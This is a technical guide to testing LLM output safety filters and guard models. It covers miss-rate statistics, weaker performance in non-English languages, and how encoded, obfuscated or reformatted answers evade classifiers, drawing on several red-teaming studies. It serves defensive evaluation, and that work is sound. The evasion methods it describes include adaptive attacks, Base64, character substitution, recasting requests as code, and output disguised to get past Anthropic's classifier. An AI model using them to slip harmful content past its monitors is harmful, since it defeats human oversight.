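The attack success rate was 0%, so according to the judge there were no harmful answers for the filters to catch. The flag rates therefore don't show how many harmful answers each filter caught or missed. If the judge was right, Llama Guard was correct to flag nothing, and InjecGuard's 73% flag rate consists entirely of false positives. The pass rates don't measure misses either. OpenAI's 27% means that about a quarter of cases went through unflagged, but the judge found none of those answers harmful.

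Another row with zero attack success, for GPT-4o, has output detection rates as high as 95%, but its figures cannot all be right. The row lists OpenAI's service as flagging 76% of the requests and letting 39% of cases through, which adds up to 115%. Many of the row's entries also match those for a different jailbreak method on the same model, which suggests a copying error.

The miss rate avoids this problem because it divides only by the answers that were actually harmful.

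Wang and colleagues come closer to this, because their pass rate for output filters counts failures to detect harmful content in the answer. Xin and colleagues do plot detection rates for successful attacks alone, but only for Mistral-7B.

When a paper gives only rates over all requests, a reader can still work out limits on the share of harmful answers that the filter caught. Let a be the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, and d the share of all answers that the filter flagged. The upper limit is d / a, or 1 if that is smaller, and assumes the filter flagged harmless answers only if it had flagged every harmful one. The lower limit is (d − (1 − a)) / a, or 0 if that is larger, and assumes the filter flagged harmful answers only if it had flagged every harmless one.

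If almost every attack succeeds, the upper and lower limits on a filter's miss rate are close together. One method produced harmful answers from Mistral-7B 98% of the time, and Llama Guard flagged 69% of the answers, so its miss rate was between 30% and 32%. By the same calculation, O3 missed between 3% and 5%, and OpenAI's service between 65% and 67%. Llama Guard detected 96% of plain harmful requests, but that figure would have been a poor guide to its performance here. If few attacks succeed, the limits can be so far apart that they are almost useless. Against Llama-2-7B, another method succeeded 17% of the time and OpenAI's service flagged 11% of answers, so its miss rate could have been anywhere from 35% to 100%.

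The finding that at least one filter caught nearly every method does not describe any single deployment, because it depends on choosing the best of six filters after the attack, while an operator has to choose in advance. PromptGuard also makes the standard far too easy to meet. Any group of filters that includes it will catch every harmful request it flags, but will also flag every harmless request, so an operator who ran all six would block all customers. Multiplying the six miss rates would not give a reliable combined rate, because filters may fail on the same answers.

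Testing a filter on a fixed set of attacks also misses attackers who adjust to it. In a preliminary test against OpenAI's moderation service, Xin and colleagues let one automated attack method check whether each answer had passed the filter and keep trying if it had not. The method's success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, against 97.6% with no filter, so the filter stopped far fewer attacks than the first figure suggested. The researchers emphasise that the filter still made the attack take more work, with about 68% more attempts on average.

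### How many tests are enough

Suppose a filter catches all 300 harmful answers in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the filter misses fewer than about one harmful answer in 100. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmful answers tested, so showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful answers without a miss.

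Small subsets of the data give much wider intervals. If a filter misses 20 of 100 harmful answers, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If it misses 2 of 10, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Estimating a separate miss rate for each language, format or harm category therefore requires enough harmful answers in each.

These calculations assume the tests are independent. Jeon and colleagues got their 42,899 answers from only 1,400 original prompts, which they ran through several models, settings and jailbreak methods. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent tests makes the interval too narrow. A tester can avoid this by calculating the interval from repeated random samples of whole prompts, with all their answers.

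Even a correct confidence interval covers only chance variation within the same kind of traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity filter for AI agents whose threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of tests), its false-positive rate should have been below about 1.6%. But on harmless replies to new request templates in new source formats, the filter flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. Raising the threshold to this level had also reduced the number of harmful cases it caught on the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

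### Guard models on unfamiliar data

Guard models often do worse on data unlike their training examples. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put harmful requests in a plausible professional setting. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

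The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were. A filter that let everything through would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Even so, the paper's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from worse detection of harmful prompts.

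The cause is less certain. Qwen3Guard's training data may have included some of the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Some of the labels are also questionable. One new prompt labeled "harmful" is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many reviewers would consider it harmless.

Young recommends choosing guard models by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B did best by that measure, and both scored about 50% on the new prompts. But they also misclassified about 35% of harmless prompts, and a filter that flags more of everything will score well on a set where 93% of the prompts are harmful. A fair comparison would first set every filter to the same false-positive rate.

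In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. This method needs no new prompts. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Ordinary testing, which draws training and test prompts from the same datasets, gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. One reason is that a probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

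Young and Fomin tested prompts. Choi and colleagues' results for answers are more mixed. ShieldGemma's F1 score fell from an average of 58.0 on public benchmarks to 9.3 on the finance, medicine and law answers, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 66.8 to 84.2. F1 depends partly on how many of the test answers are harmful, so small differences between test sets mean little, but these are large. Filters can also miss harm expressed in specialist wording. Gugg et al. (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, found that rewriting benchmark inputs for specialist fields generally reduced the harm that classifiers detected.

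Choi and colleagues' guard model, ExpGuard, scored 92.7 on the specialist answers, more than 15 points above WildGuard. Its training data came from the same pipeline as the test, but it still scored 92.0 when the researchers retrained it without the specialist data. The specialist data therefore explains little of its lead on answers, and some of that lead may come from familiarity with the style of the models that wrote those answers.

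## Testing the filter across languages

A language model can write fluent Thai or Swahili even when its filter was trained almost entirely on English examples. Testers therefore need to measure the miss rate separately for each language the service handles. Many multilingual studies test filters only on requests. Their results can show that a filter performs poorly in a language, but they don't measure how many harmful answers it lets through.

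### Why a filter can lag behind its model

Labelled examples of harm are scarce outside English, which may make filters less accurate in other languages. In scores that Lenin and colleagues collected for filters that read answers, WildGuard, whose training data was mostly English, averaged an F1 score of 81.4 on six English benchmarks and 63.5 on a benchmark in 17 languages. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version, which its developers say covers 119 languages, scored 83.6 in English and 78.1 on the multilingual benchmark. The English and multilingual tests contain different conversations, so neither drop measures the effect of language alone, but WildGuard's drop is about three times as large.

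Developers often make up for missing data by translating English examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that guard models advertised as covering 17 and 119 languages both rely substantially on machine translation. Translated examples keep the topics and phrasing of English speakers and leave out local slurs, slang and disputes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early request filter that learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because its developers had translated only the harmful examples. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in each language.

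Filters are also usually much smaller than the models they guard, and small models tend to know fewer languages well. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained guard models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, the two had nearly equal F1 scores in English, 94.4 and 93.9, so a developer who tested only in English would have no reason to choose the larger one. On the translated requests, the small model scored 73.6 and the large one 86.4.

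Tokenisation can add to the problem. A tokeniser built mainly from English text cuts words in other scripts into many short pieces, so the same answer takes up more of the filter's input limit. HaloGuard 2.0 does not score the middle of very long answers, and an answer in such a script could reach that length in fewer sentences.

The models themselves are sometimes more vulnerable in English, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that this was true of 22 of 61 configurations when English was compared with low-resource languages, which have little training text.

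### What one average can hide

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers in each of sixteen languages and 40% in a seventeenth. Its average recall across languages is (16 × 90 + 40) / 17, or 87%, which could easily be mistaken for slightly weaker performance in every language. But the filter misses 60% of harmful answers in the seventeenth language, six times the rate in the others. Weighting the average by traffic can make the gap even harder to see. If only 1% of harmful answers are in that language, overall recall is 89.5%.

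Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, can be used to look for such gaps. The researchers had GPT-4o translate the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English collection of requests and answers, into 16 other languages. Each translation kept the label of its English original. Their best guard model had an F1 score of 87.1 on the requests and 74.1 on the answers, so its score on requests would have been a poor guide to how well it filters outputs.

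The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.1 on the benchmark's answers. Lenin and colleagues report its errors by group of languages:

| Language | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
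| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 83.1 |

The filter misses almost five times as many harmful answers in Hindi as in English. Lowering the Hindi miss rate to the English level would reduce the average miss rate by only about one percentage point.

The gap between Hindi and English is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark has the same 1,709 conversations in every language, and 16.6% of the answers are harmful, or about 284 per language. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 18% to 27% in Hindi and about 3% to 8% in English. Harder topics don't explain the gap either, because the conversations are the same.

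Faulty translation could still account for part of the gap. If a translation lost the harmful detail, the filter would be right to pass it, but the test would count a miss. Kumar and colleagues had three people check each of 50 items per language, drawn from both the training and the test data. The annotators gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100, and the majority label almost always stayed the same after translation. But 50 items are too few to rule out a problem in one language, and individual annotators agreed only moderately on what was harmful. Having a Hindi speaker read the missed answers, of which there are only about 63, would help a great deal.

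A different threshold for Hindi would not solve the problem either, because the filter's miss rate and false-positive rate are both higher than in English. If the filter were only too lenient in Hindi, it would flag fewer harmless answers than in English. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but raise the false-positive rate, which is already 12.8%.

HaloGuard's overall score is 5.0 points above that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the best earlier filter tested on the same labels. This lead deserves some caution because 18.2 points of HaloGuard's score came from a second round of training. As with the English version, that round used new examples based on the filter's errors in the test itself. Before it, after training on Kumar and colleagues' data, HaloGuard scored 64.9, well below several older filters. The lead over the best alternative may also be smaller than 5.0 points,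 because another guard model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, scored 80.0 under a slightly different procedure.

### Tests that start from local usage

A benchmark translated from English omits harms that English speakers never wrote about. Even within one language, a word's meaning can vary by region. For example, the Chinese word *xífù* usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere.

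*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested request filters on Taiwanese usage. The researchers collected prompts from a Taiwanese chat assistant and posts from a popular bulletin board, had people label the suspicious ones, and used a language model to write more harmful examples. Llama Guard 3 caught 56.4% of the 133 harmful prompts in a held-out set of 665. After the researchers trained it on their data, it caught 94.0%, and its false-positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%.

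About 69% of Llama Guard's misses used a local style of question that looks like idle gossip but carries an insult or a harmful request. Other misses used Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters, which a reader of standard Mandarin might not recognise. In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics, including a request for a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

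The jump from 56.4% to 94.0% may reflect the filter learning Chinese in general as well as Taiwanese usage. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of filters for Polish, lists eight languages that Llama Guard supports, and Chinese is not one of them. Qwen3Guard and NemoGuard are better comparisons for isolating the effect of local usage, because they had far more Mandarin training data. Both still had lower F1 scores than the local filter.

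The way Chu and colleagues built the test also favours their filter. They drew the training and test prompts from the same pool. They also used two existing moderation services to choose which texts people would read, and took the harmless examples from those with low scores. The harmful examples would therefore leave out any harm that both services missed, and the harmless ones would be easier than average to classify.

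In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained small filters on 6,885 Polish texts that more than 1,500 volunteers had rated. They then ran several filters on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. People checked every flagged prompt using each filter's own definition of harm. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | Precision | False-positive rate |
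|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, 0.1 billion parameters | 85 | 66 | 78% | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 32% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 323 | 44 | 14% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 581 | 66 | 11% | 17.2% |

The filters caught broadly similar numbers of harmful prompts and differed mainly in how many harmless ones they flagged. A test containing only harmful prompts cannot measure that error. HerBERT-PL-Guard is as small as Bielik Guard but was trained partly on translated data, which suggests that native Polish examples helped Bielik Guard. The two filters also use different definitions of harm, so the training data may not be the only reason for the difference.

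Nobody labelled the prompts that all the filters passed, so the experiment gives no miss rate, but a separate test gives some idea of it. The smallest Bielik Guard caught 55.7% of 520 toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime. The previous version, which flagged crime more readily, caught 70.2%. Some of the precision in the table therefore came from accepting more misses.

Non-English test sets can also have bad labels. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) ran five filters on requests in 18 languages and found large differences between languages for all five filters. One filter flagged a question about causing a train crash in English but passed it in four of the nine translations. But the same test set labels "What are the duties of a good wife?" as harmful, so a filter that passes this question in every language will appear to miss a harmful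 request in each.

### When the policy is in another language

Some filters receive their policy as written instructions, so a tester has to consider the language of both the policy and the answer. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* examines this with answers to questions about asylum. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in English and had a person check the Farsi translations. Three language models answered all 60 questions, and three guardrails judged each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

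Two of the guardrails score answers on a five-point scale, and for these the researchers counted a disagreement when the scores differed by at least two points. The third, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano used as a judge, gives only a pass or fail.

| Guardrail | Answers judged differently when the policy changed language |
|---|---|
| Glider | 36–53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10–21% |
| FlowJudge | 0–3.3% |

The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers. FlowJudge looks the most reliable, but the researchers warn that it may have been lenient in both languages. It gave most answers high scores, which left little room for disagreement. Its scores were higher than a Farsi-speaking researcher's by 0.39 to 1.18 points on Farsi answers and 0.36 to 0.43 points on English ones. A filter can therefore give consistent verdicts under both policies and still be weaker in one language.

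Changing the policy language also changed the number of false alarms. The researcher found no failures among Mistral Small's 30 English answers, but GPT-5-nano marked 11 of them as failures under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. In some Farsi cases, it confused the user's question with the model's answer. This matters for any classifier that reads both, because the question may mention something the answer does not recommend.

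Some of these disagreements may be random. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once per policy, and a judge can give different verdicts on the same text under the same policy. A tester can estimate this random disagreement by running the English policy twice and comparing the verdicts, then check whether switching to the Farsi policy produces more disagreement.

The scenarios also show why a general safety policy may be too narrow. Advising people to contact their embassy is harmless for most travellers, but it could expose a political refugee to persecution. A filter with no rule for such cases would pass the advice in either language. One person assigned all the human scores, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

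### What providers say they support

Providers use the word "supported" in different ways. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a language as "supported" if AWS has tested the filter's models in it, and as "optimized and supported" if AWS has also tuned them for it. AWS says its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. Microsoft names eight languages in which it has specifically trained and tested its content-safety models, and says the models may work in others, with varying quality.

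| Filter | Stated language coverage |
|---|---|
| AWS content filters and denied topics, Standard tier | Up to 60 languages |
| AWS denied topics, Classic tier | English, French and Spanish |
| Azure's main content-safety models | Trained and tested in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese |
| Azure checks for protected material, unsupported factual claims and standard custom categories | English only |

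AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) gives the figure of 60. AWS's *GuardrailTopicsTier* lists the three languages for the older tier of denied topics, which are subjects a customer chooses to forbid. A customer could therefore have a Standard-tier filter that handles Polish and a Classic-tier topic ban that does not. Microsoft's *language support* page lists the English-only limit on some Azure features, which means a bank's custom category could fail in German even though the main hate and violence filter works there.

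A claim about how many languages a model was trained on is weaker than a claim of either kind of support. When Microsoft launched its text service, it said that the model had learned from more than 100 languages but was designed to support eight. The eight do not include Hindi, Arabic or Russian. Both companies advise customers to run their own tests. This is sensible even for a supported language, because a customer who knows that the provider tested a filter still doesn't know how much harm it missed.

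In a 2025 study, Kumar and colleagues tested two other services on MultiJail's requests. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 82.6 in English and 66.9 on the translations, while Google's scored 83.1 and 80.9. The English scores were almost the same, so a customer with users in several languages could not have used them to choose between the services. Both companies may have changed their services since the study.

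### Mixed languages, dialects and romanised text

People often switch languages within a sentence, write in dialect, or type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. A benchmark with one score per language doesn't show how a filter handles any of these, so each needs its own test set.

For mixed-language text, Kumar and colleagues compared English, translated and mixed versions of the same safety dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

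| Filter | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| Google's moderation service | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

Most filters did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, perhaps because the remaining English words made the harm easier to detect. But on another set of mixed-language requests, MD-Judge's score fell from 91.2 in English to 50.0. The result evidently depends on how the text mixes its languages, so a tester should record which languages it contains and which one carries the harmful details. HaloGuard's developers trained it only on examples in a single language and say it covers mixed text only partly.

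Native speakers need to write the dialect test prompts, because translating a standard sentence into dialect may not produce what people really write. The Taiwanese results show that local phrasing and borrowed words can get past a filter that handles standard text.

A filter may have learned a language in only one script, so it may miss harmful text that has been romanised. To isolate the effect of script, a tester can ask bilingual writers to produce the same answers in both scripts. If the filter misses 10% of harmful Hindi answers in Devanagari and 40% in Latin letters, the subject cannot explain the difference. Romanisation has no single standard spelling, so several people should write the samples. Testers should also check text with missing accents. Wróbel and colleagues altered their Polish test texts in 15 ways, including changes to accents, capitals, characters and spacing, and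 the smallest Bielik Guard's recall dropped from 81% to 62%. That drop combines all the changes, so the effect of accents alone cannot be separated out.

### Choosing a remedy

An operator needs native test data first, because there is no other way to tell whether a repair worked. This data is expensive to produce. Having three people read 300 harmful answers in each of 17 languages takes 15,300 judgements, not counting the harmless answers needed to set thresholds. Native sets also make languages harder to compare, because the Thai set may contain more difficult topics than the French one. To solve this, the operator can add a shared set of carefully translated answers to isolate the effect of language, and use the native sets to find local harms.

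**Translating before filtering** lets an operator use a good English filter on other languages. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system that detects a text's language, translates the text into English if necessary and passes it to a 3-billion-parameter safety model. On 500 answers translated into 132 languages, the system's accuracy was 97.2% in English but only 70.4% across all the languages. The safety model was the same throughout, so most of the loss probably comes from translation, including errors in the researchers' translations of the test answers.

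In one Maithili example, a message about burning down local government offices came out in English as a remark about the Gaza Strip and moving a family's district office. The filter still flagged it because the translation mentioned damaging a building, but a slightly worse translation could have left out the harm altogether. A bad translation can also make harmless text look dangerous. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had seen too little harmful text, and they trained theirs on a million further examples. The translations improved greatly, but they remained much worse in languages that the original model had not covered.

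Translation also adds delay and the cost of running another model. It works better with a filter that checks finished answers than with one that checks each token as it is generated, because a translator may need the end of a sentence before it can translate the beginning. If the language detector misidentifies romanised Hindi as English, the text may reach the safety model untranslated.

**A filter for each language** can learn local usage and may need few resources to train. Chu and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics processor. A version trained on only 1,078 examples caught 97.7% of the harmful test prompts, but it flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.2% for the main version. Finding and labelling the examples takes more work than training, as does maintaining a separate filter, threshold and test set for every language. The operator also has to send each answer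 to the right filter. Mixed-language text may not suit any of the filters, and Wróbel and colleagues have not tested theirs even on other Slavic languages.

**Classifiers built on shared representations** try to avoid needing training data in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a text classifier on translated examples in 13 of them, expecting what it learns to carry over to the rest. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, instead use the activations of the guarded model. They look for the layer at which a sentence and its translation produce the most similar activations, using the score

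U = average similarity of sentences to their own translations − average similarity to translations of other sentences

The second term is necessary because a layer where all sentences look alike would otherwise get a high score. The best layer in Llama 3.3 70B was the 57th. Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using about half the languages. The classifier judged requests in 53 natural languages with an average accuracy of 86.2%. Because the main model had already done most of the computation, the classifier took 0.04 seconds on a test where the fastest separate guard model took 4.85 seconds.

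Like any activation probe, OmniGuard needs access to the guarded model, and it works poorly in languages that the model handles poorly. Its average accuracy may also overstate its performance, because some of the test sets contain only harmful requests. Its accuracy was about 94% on MultiJail, which contains only harmful requests, but only 69% and 73% on Thai and Ukrainian sets that also contain harmless text.

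*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tests this weakness by training a probe on English requests and measuring how well it separates harmful from harmless requests in other languages. With ordinary harmless requests, the probe's AUC was 1.000 in French and 0.977 in Amharic. With harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it was 0.993 in French but 0.561 in Amharic, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe may have learned to spot sensitive topics in Amharic without learning to tell whether a request was harmful. Anyone testing such a classifier therefore needs closely matched harmless examples in every language, which brings back much of the expense that shared representations were meant to avoid.

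Even a probe that ranks requests correctly may need a different threshold for each language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that when models fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages, signs of harm are often still readable inside them, though the signal is weaker. A threshold set on English would then miss harmful requests even though the probe ranked them above the harmless ones. The operator can correct this with a sample of ordinary traffic in each language, if the service has enough users in that language to supply one.

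## Testing encoded and reformatted output

A filter can fail to read an answer even in a language it handles well. The model might encode the harmful text, replacing each character with others by a fixed rule, or put it in an unusual format, such as inside a program. This creates a coverage gap when the model can write the form accurately, the user can turn it back into plain text, and the filter cannot read it.

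The gap arises because a large model usually understands unusual text better than the filter does. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of how text passes between the stages of AI systems, notes that a model can work out what a misspelled word means, while an exact-match filter doesn't recognise it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses the term "mismatched generalization" for a related weakness in trained refusals, where a model can handle unusual text but its safety training doesn't extend to it. A filter trained on plain sentences can fail on unusual text in the same way.

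### What the filter would need

It helps to sort the forms by what a filter would need in order to read them, because each calls for a different repair.

| What the filter needs | Kinds of output |
|---|---|
| Simple rules that restore normal spelling | Look-alike letters from other alphabets, digits in place of letters, extra spaces, repeated characters |
| A decoder for a published scheme | Base64, which programs use to send files as text, and other standard encodings |
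| Training on the format | Program code, tables and data files |
| Information that only the user holds | Encrypted text and private codes |

An exchange classifier may have the information needed to read a private code, which an output-only classifier lacks, because the model has to learn the code from somewhere, often from the request. The same is true of coded wording that makes sense only alongside the request. Strong encryption is harder to check, because a filter may detect that the user asked for it and still be unable to read the result.

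Reformatting can hide harmful content from a filter as much as encoding does. Xin and colleagues tested filters on harmful requests recast as programming tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. Because all the requests are harmful, the share each filter flags is its recall.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Recast as programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 56% |
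| O3 | 99% | 98% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 100% |

InjecGuard caught fewer than half of the plain requests and all of the recast ones, which suggests that it was reacting to the format. It might also flag a harmless programming task written in the same way. Some of O3's 98% could come from the same reaction. Xin and colleagues report false-positive rates for plain requests, which don't show how often harmless recast requests would be flagged.

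The results for answers are less clear. OpenAI's service flagged 24% of the answers, Llama Guard 61% and O3 82%, but the judge found only 38% of the answers harmful. OpenAI's service must therefore have missed at least 37% of the harmful answers, and O3 at most 47%. Llama Guard could have missed anywhere from 0% to 100%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which filter missed the fewest harmful answers.

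### Building the test

A tester can reuse the labelled answers from the main test, both the harmful ones and their harmless counterparts, and use software to convert them into each encoding or format being tested. If the conversion is exactly reversible, the labels stay correct, and a change in the filter's verdict cannot be due to the subject or wording.

A judge can change its verdict by chance, even when the text is unaltered. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, sent the same altered texts to eight judges and classifiers. They compared each alteration's effect on verdicts with how often a judge changed its verdict when it saw an unaltered text again. They used 100 cases per condition, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

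The tester also needs to know whether the guarded model can write each encoding or format correctly. The tester can check this by having the model convert harmless passages, decoding the results and comparing them with the originals. Suppose a filter misses 90% of harmful answers in one encoding, but the model writes that encoding correctly only 10% of the time. Roughly 9% of attempts would produce a usable answer that gets past the filter. If the filter misses 30% of answers in another encoding that the model writes correctly 95% of the time, the figure is about 28.5%, so the second gap is more urgent despite its lower miss rate. These estimates assume that the model tries to answer every time and that its mistakes don't change the filter's miss rate.

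### Normalising and decoding first

The easiest defence is to convert a copy of the answer to plain text and run the filter on that copy. The user still receives the original, so the conversion cannot spoil a harmless answer.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how normalising text affects a small Polish classifier. Their software replaces look-alike letters, closes up spaced-out words, removes repeated characters and turns digits back into letters. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and measured the classifier's F1 score, averaged over five categories of harm, with and without this step. The classifier scored 49.6 on the unaltered prompts.

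| Alteration | Without normalising | With normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| Digits for letters | 41.5 | 47.1 |
| Extra spaces | 40.9 | 48.5 |
| Repeated characters | 29.6 | 47.6 |
| Missing accents | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Several alterations combined | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| Average | 40.5 | 47.3 |

Normalising the text recovered about three quarters of the average loss without any retraining. It fully reversed the look-alike letter substitutions but recovered only about half the loss from combined alterations. The software doesn't restore missing accents, because it often can't determine which accent belongs there.

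These results are probably better than an operator would get against a determined user. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that the software was reversing alterations they had made themselves. The classifier had also seen three of the six alterations in training. The test contains almost no harmless text, so it cannot show whether normalising causes more false positives.

Rules that convert substituted characters back to ordinary letters sometimes alter legitimate text. A rule that turns digits into letters can make a word out of a product code, so Górski and colleagues' software leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged. Replacing Greek or Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would scramble a real answer in Greek or Russian. A multilingual service would have to identify the language first, or apply the rule only to words that mix alphabets.

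An output filter needs a decoder to check text in standard encodings. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends checking text against the policy again after any step that transforms it, such as decoding. The filter can look for passages that seem encoded, decode them, and classify both versions. This fails if the decoder doesn't support the scheme or if the filter misses a short encoded passage inside ordinary prose. The text may also have been encoded several times. Since the decoder has to stop at some point, any text that is still unreadable then should be counted as unchecked rather than safe.

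Streaming also makes decoding harder. A decoder can handle some encodings piece by piece, but when text is written backwards, its opening words arrive last. The service may have to hold back an encoded block until it is complete, even if it streams everything else.

### Using a stronger filter

An operator can instead train the filter to read altered text directly. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model for Russian and English. They altered training examples in eight ways, and included harmless examples as well as harmful ones so that the filter would not learn to treat altered text as harmful.

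The paper tests the filter on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests on matching topics, first unaltered and then in eight altered forms. The filter missed 4.1% of the unaltered harmful requests and flagged 5.3% of the unaltered harmless ones. When the requests were altered, it missed 12.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 13.9% of the harmless ones. The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for unaltered requests, but that figure includes thousands of other harmless requests, so comparing it with the 13.9% would exaggerate the effect of the alterations.

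The false positive rate was highest, at 26.2%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Users make this mistake when they type Russian with the keyboard set to English, so a filter that blocks such text will annoy people who aren't trying to hide anything.

An earlier version of the filter had missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form. The software that made the training examples converted a few letters differently from the software that made the test, and the filter failed to handle the difference. After the researchers made the two match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Because they made more than one change, the letters may not account for the whole drop. Still, a filter trained on one version of an encoding may fail on a slightly different one, so a tester should include versions that were not in the training data.

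Over six rounds of added data and one change to the training objective, Oblakov and colleagues repeatedly found that catching more altered harmful requests meant blocking more altered harmless ones, or the reverse. They kept the model the same size throughout, so a larger one might do better. Their comparison with other guard models gives some support for this:

| Filter | Unaltered: harmful missed | Unaltered: harmless flagged | Altered: harmful missed | Altered: harmless flagged |
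|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6 billion parameters | 5% | 2% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 14% | 7% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 8% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 43% | 2% | 38% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 38% | 7% | 16% | 24% |

The larger Qwen3Guard makes fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one. Llama Guard 4 misses far fewer harmful requests when they are altered, but it also flags 24% of the altered harmless requests, which a test with only harmful examples would not show. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore probably a reaction to odd-looking text.

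F1 would mislead a tester here. The larger Qwen3Guard's F1 rises from 80 on the unaltered requests to 89 on the altered ones, even though both of its error rates get worse. It rises because about 43% of the altered requests are harmful, compared with 8% of the unaltered ones.

All these figures are for requests, not answers.

A filter can also become stronger by reading more of the conversation. An older Anthropic system had one classifier for requests and another that read only the answers. Red-teamers got past it by having the model disguise its output, sometimes after splitting the request into parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes replacing that system with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail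 an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks in about 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

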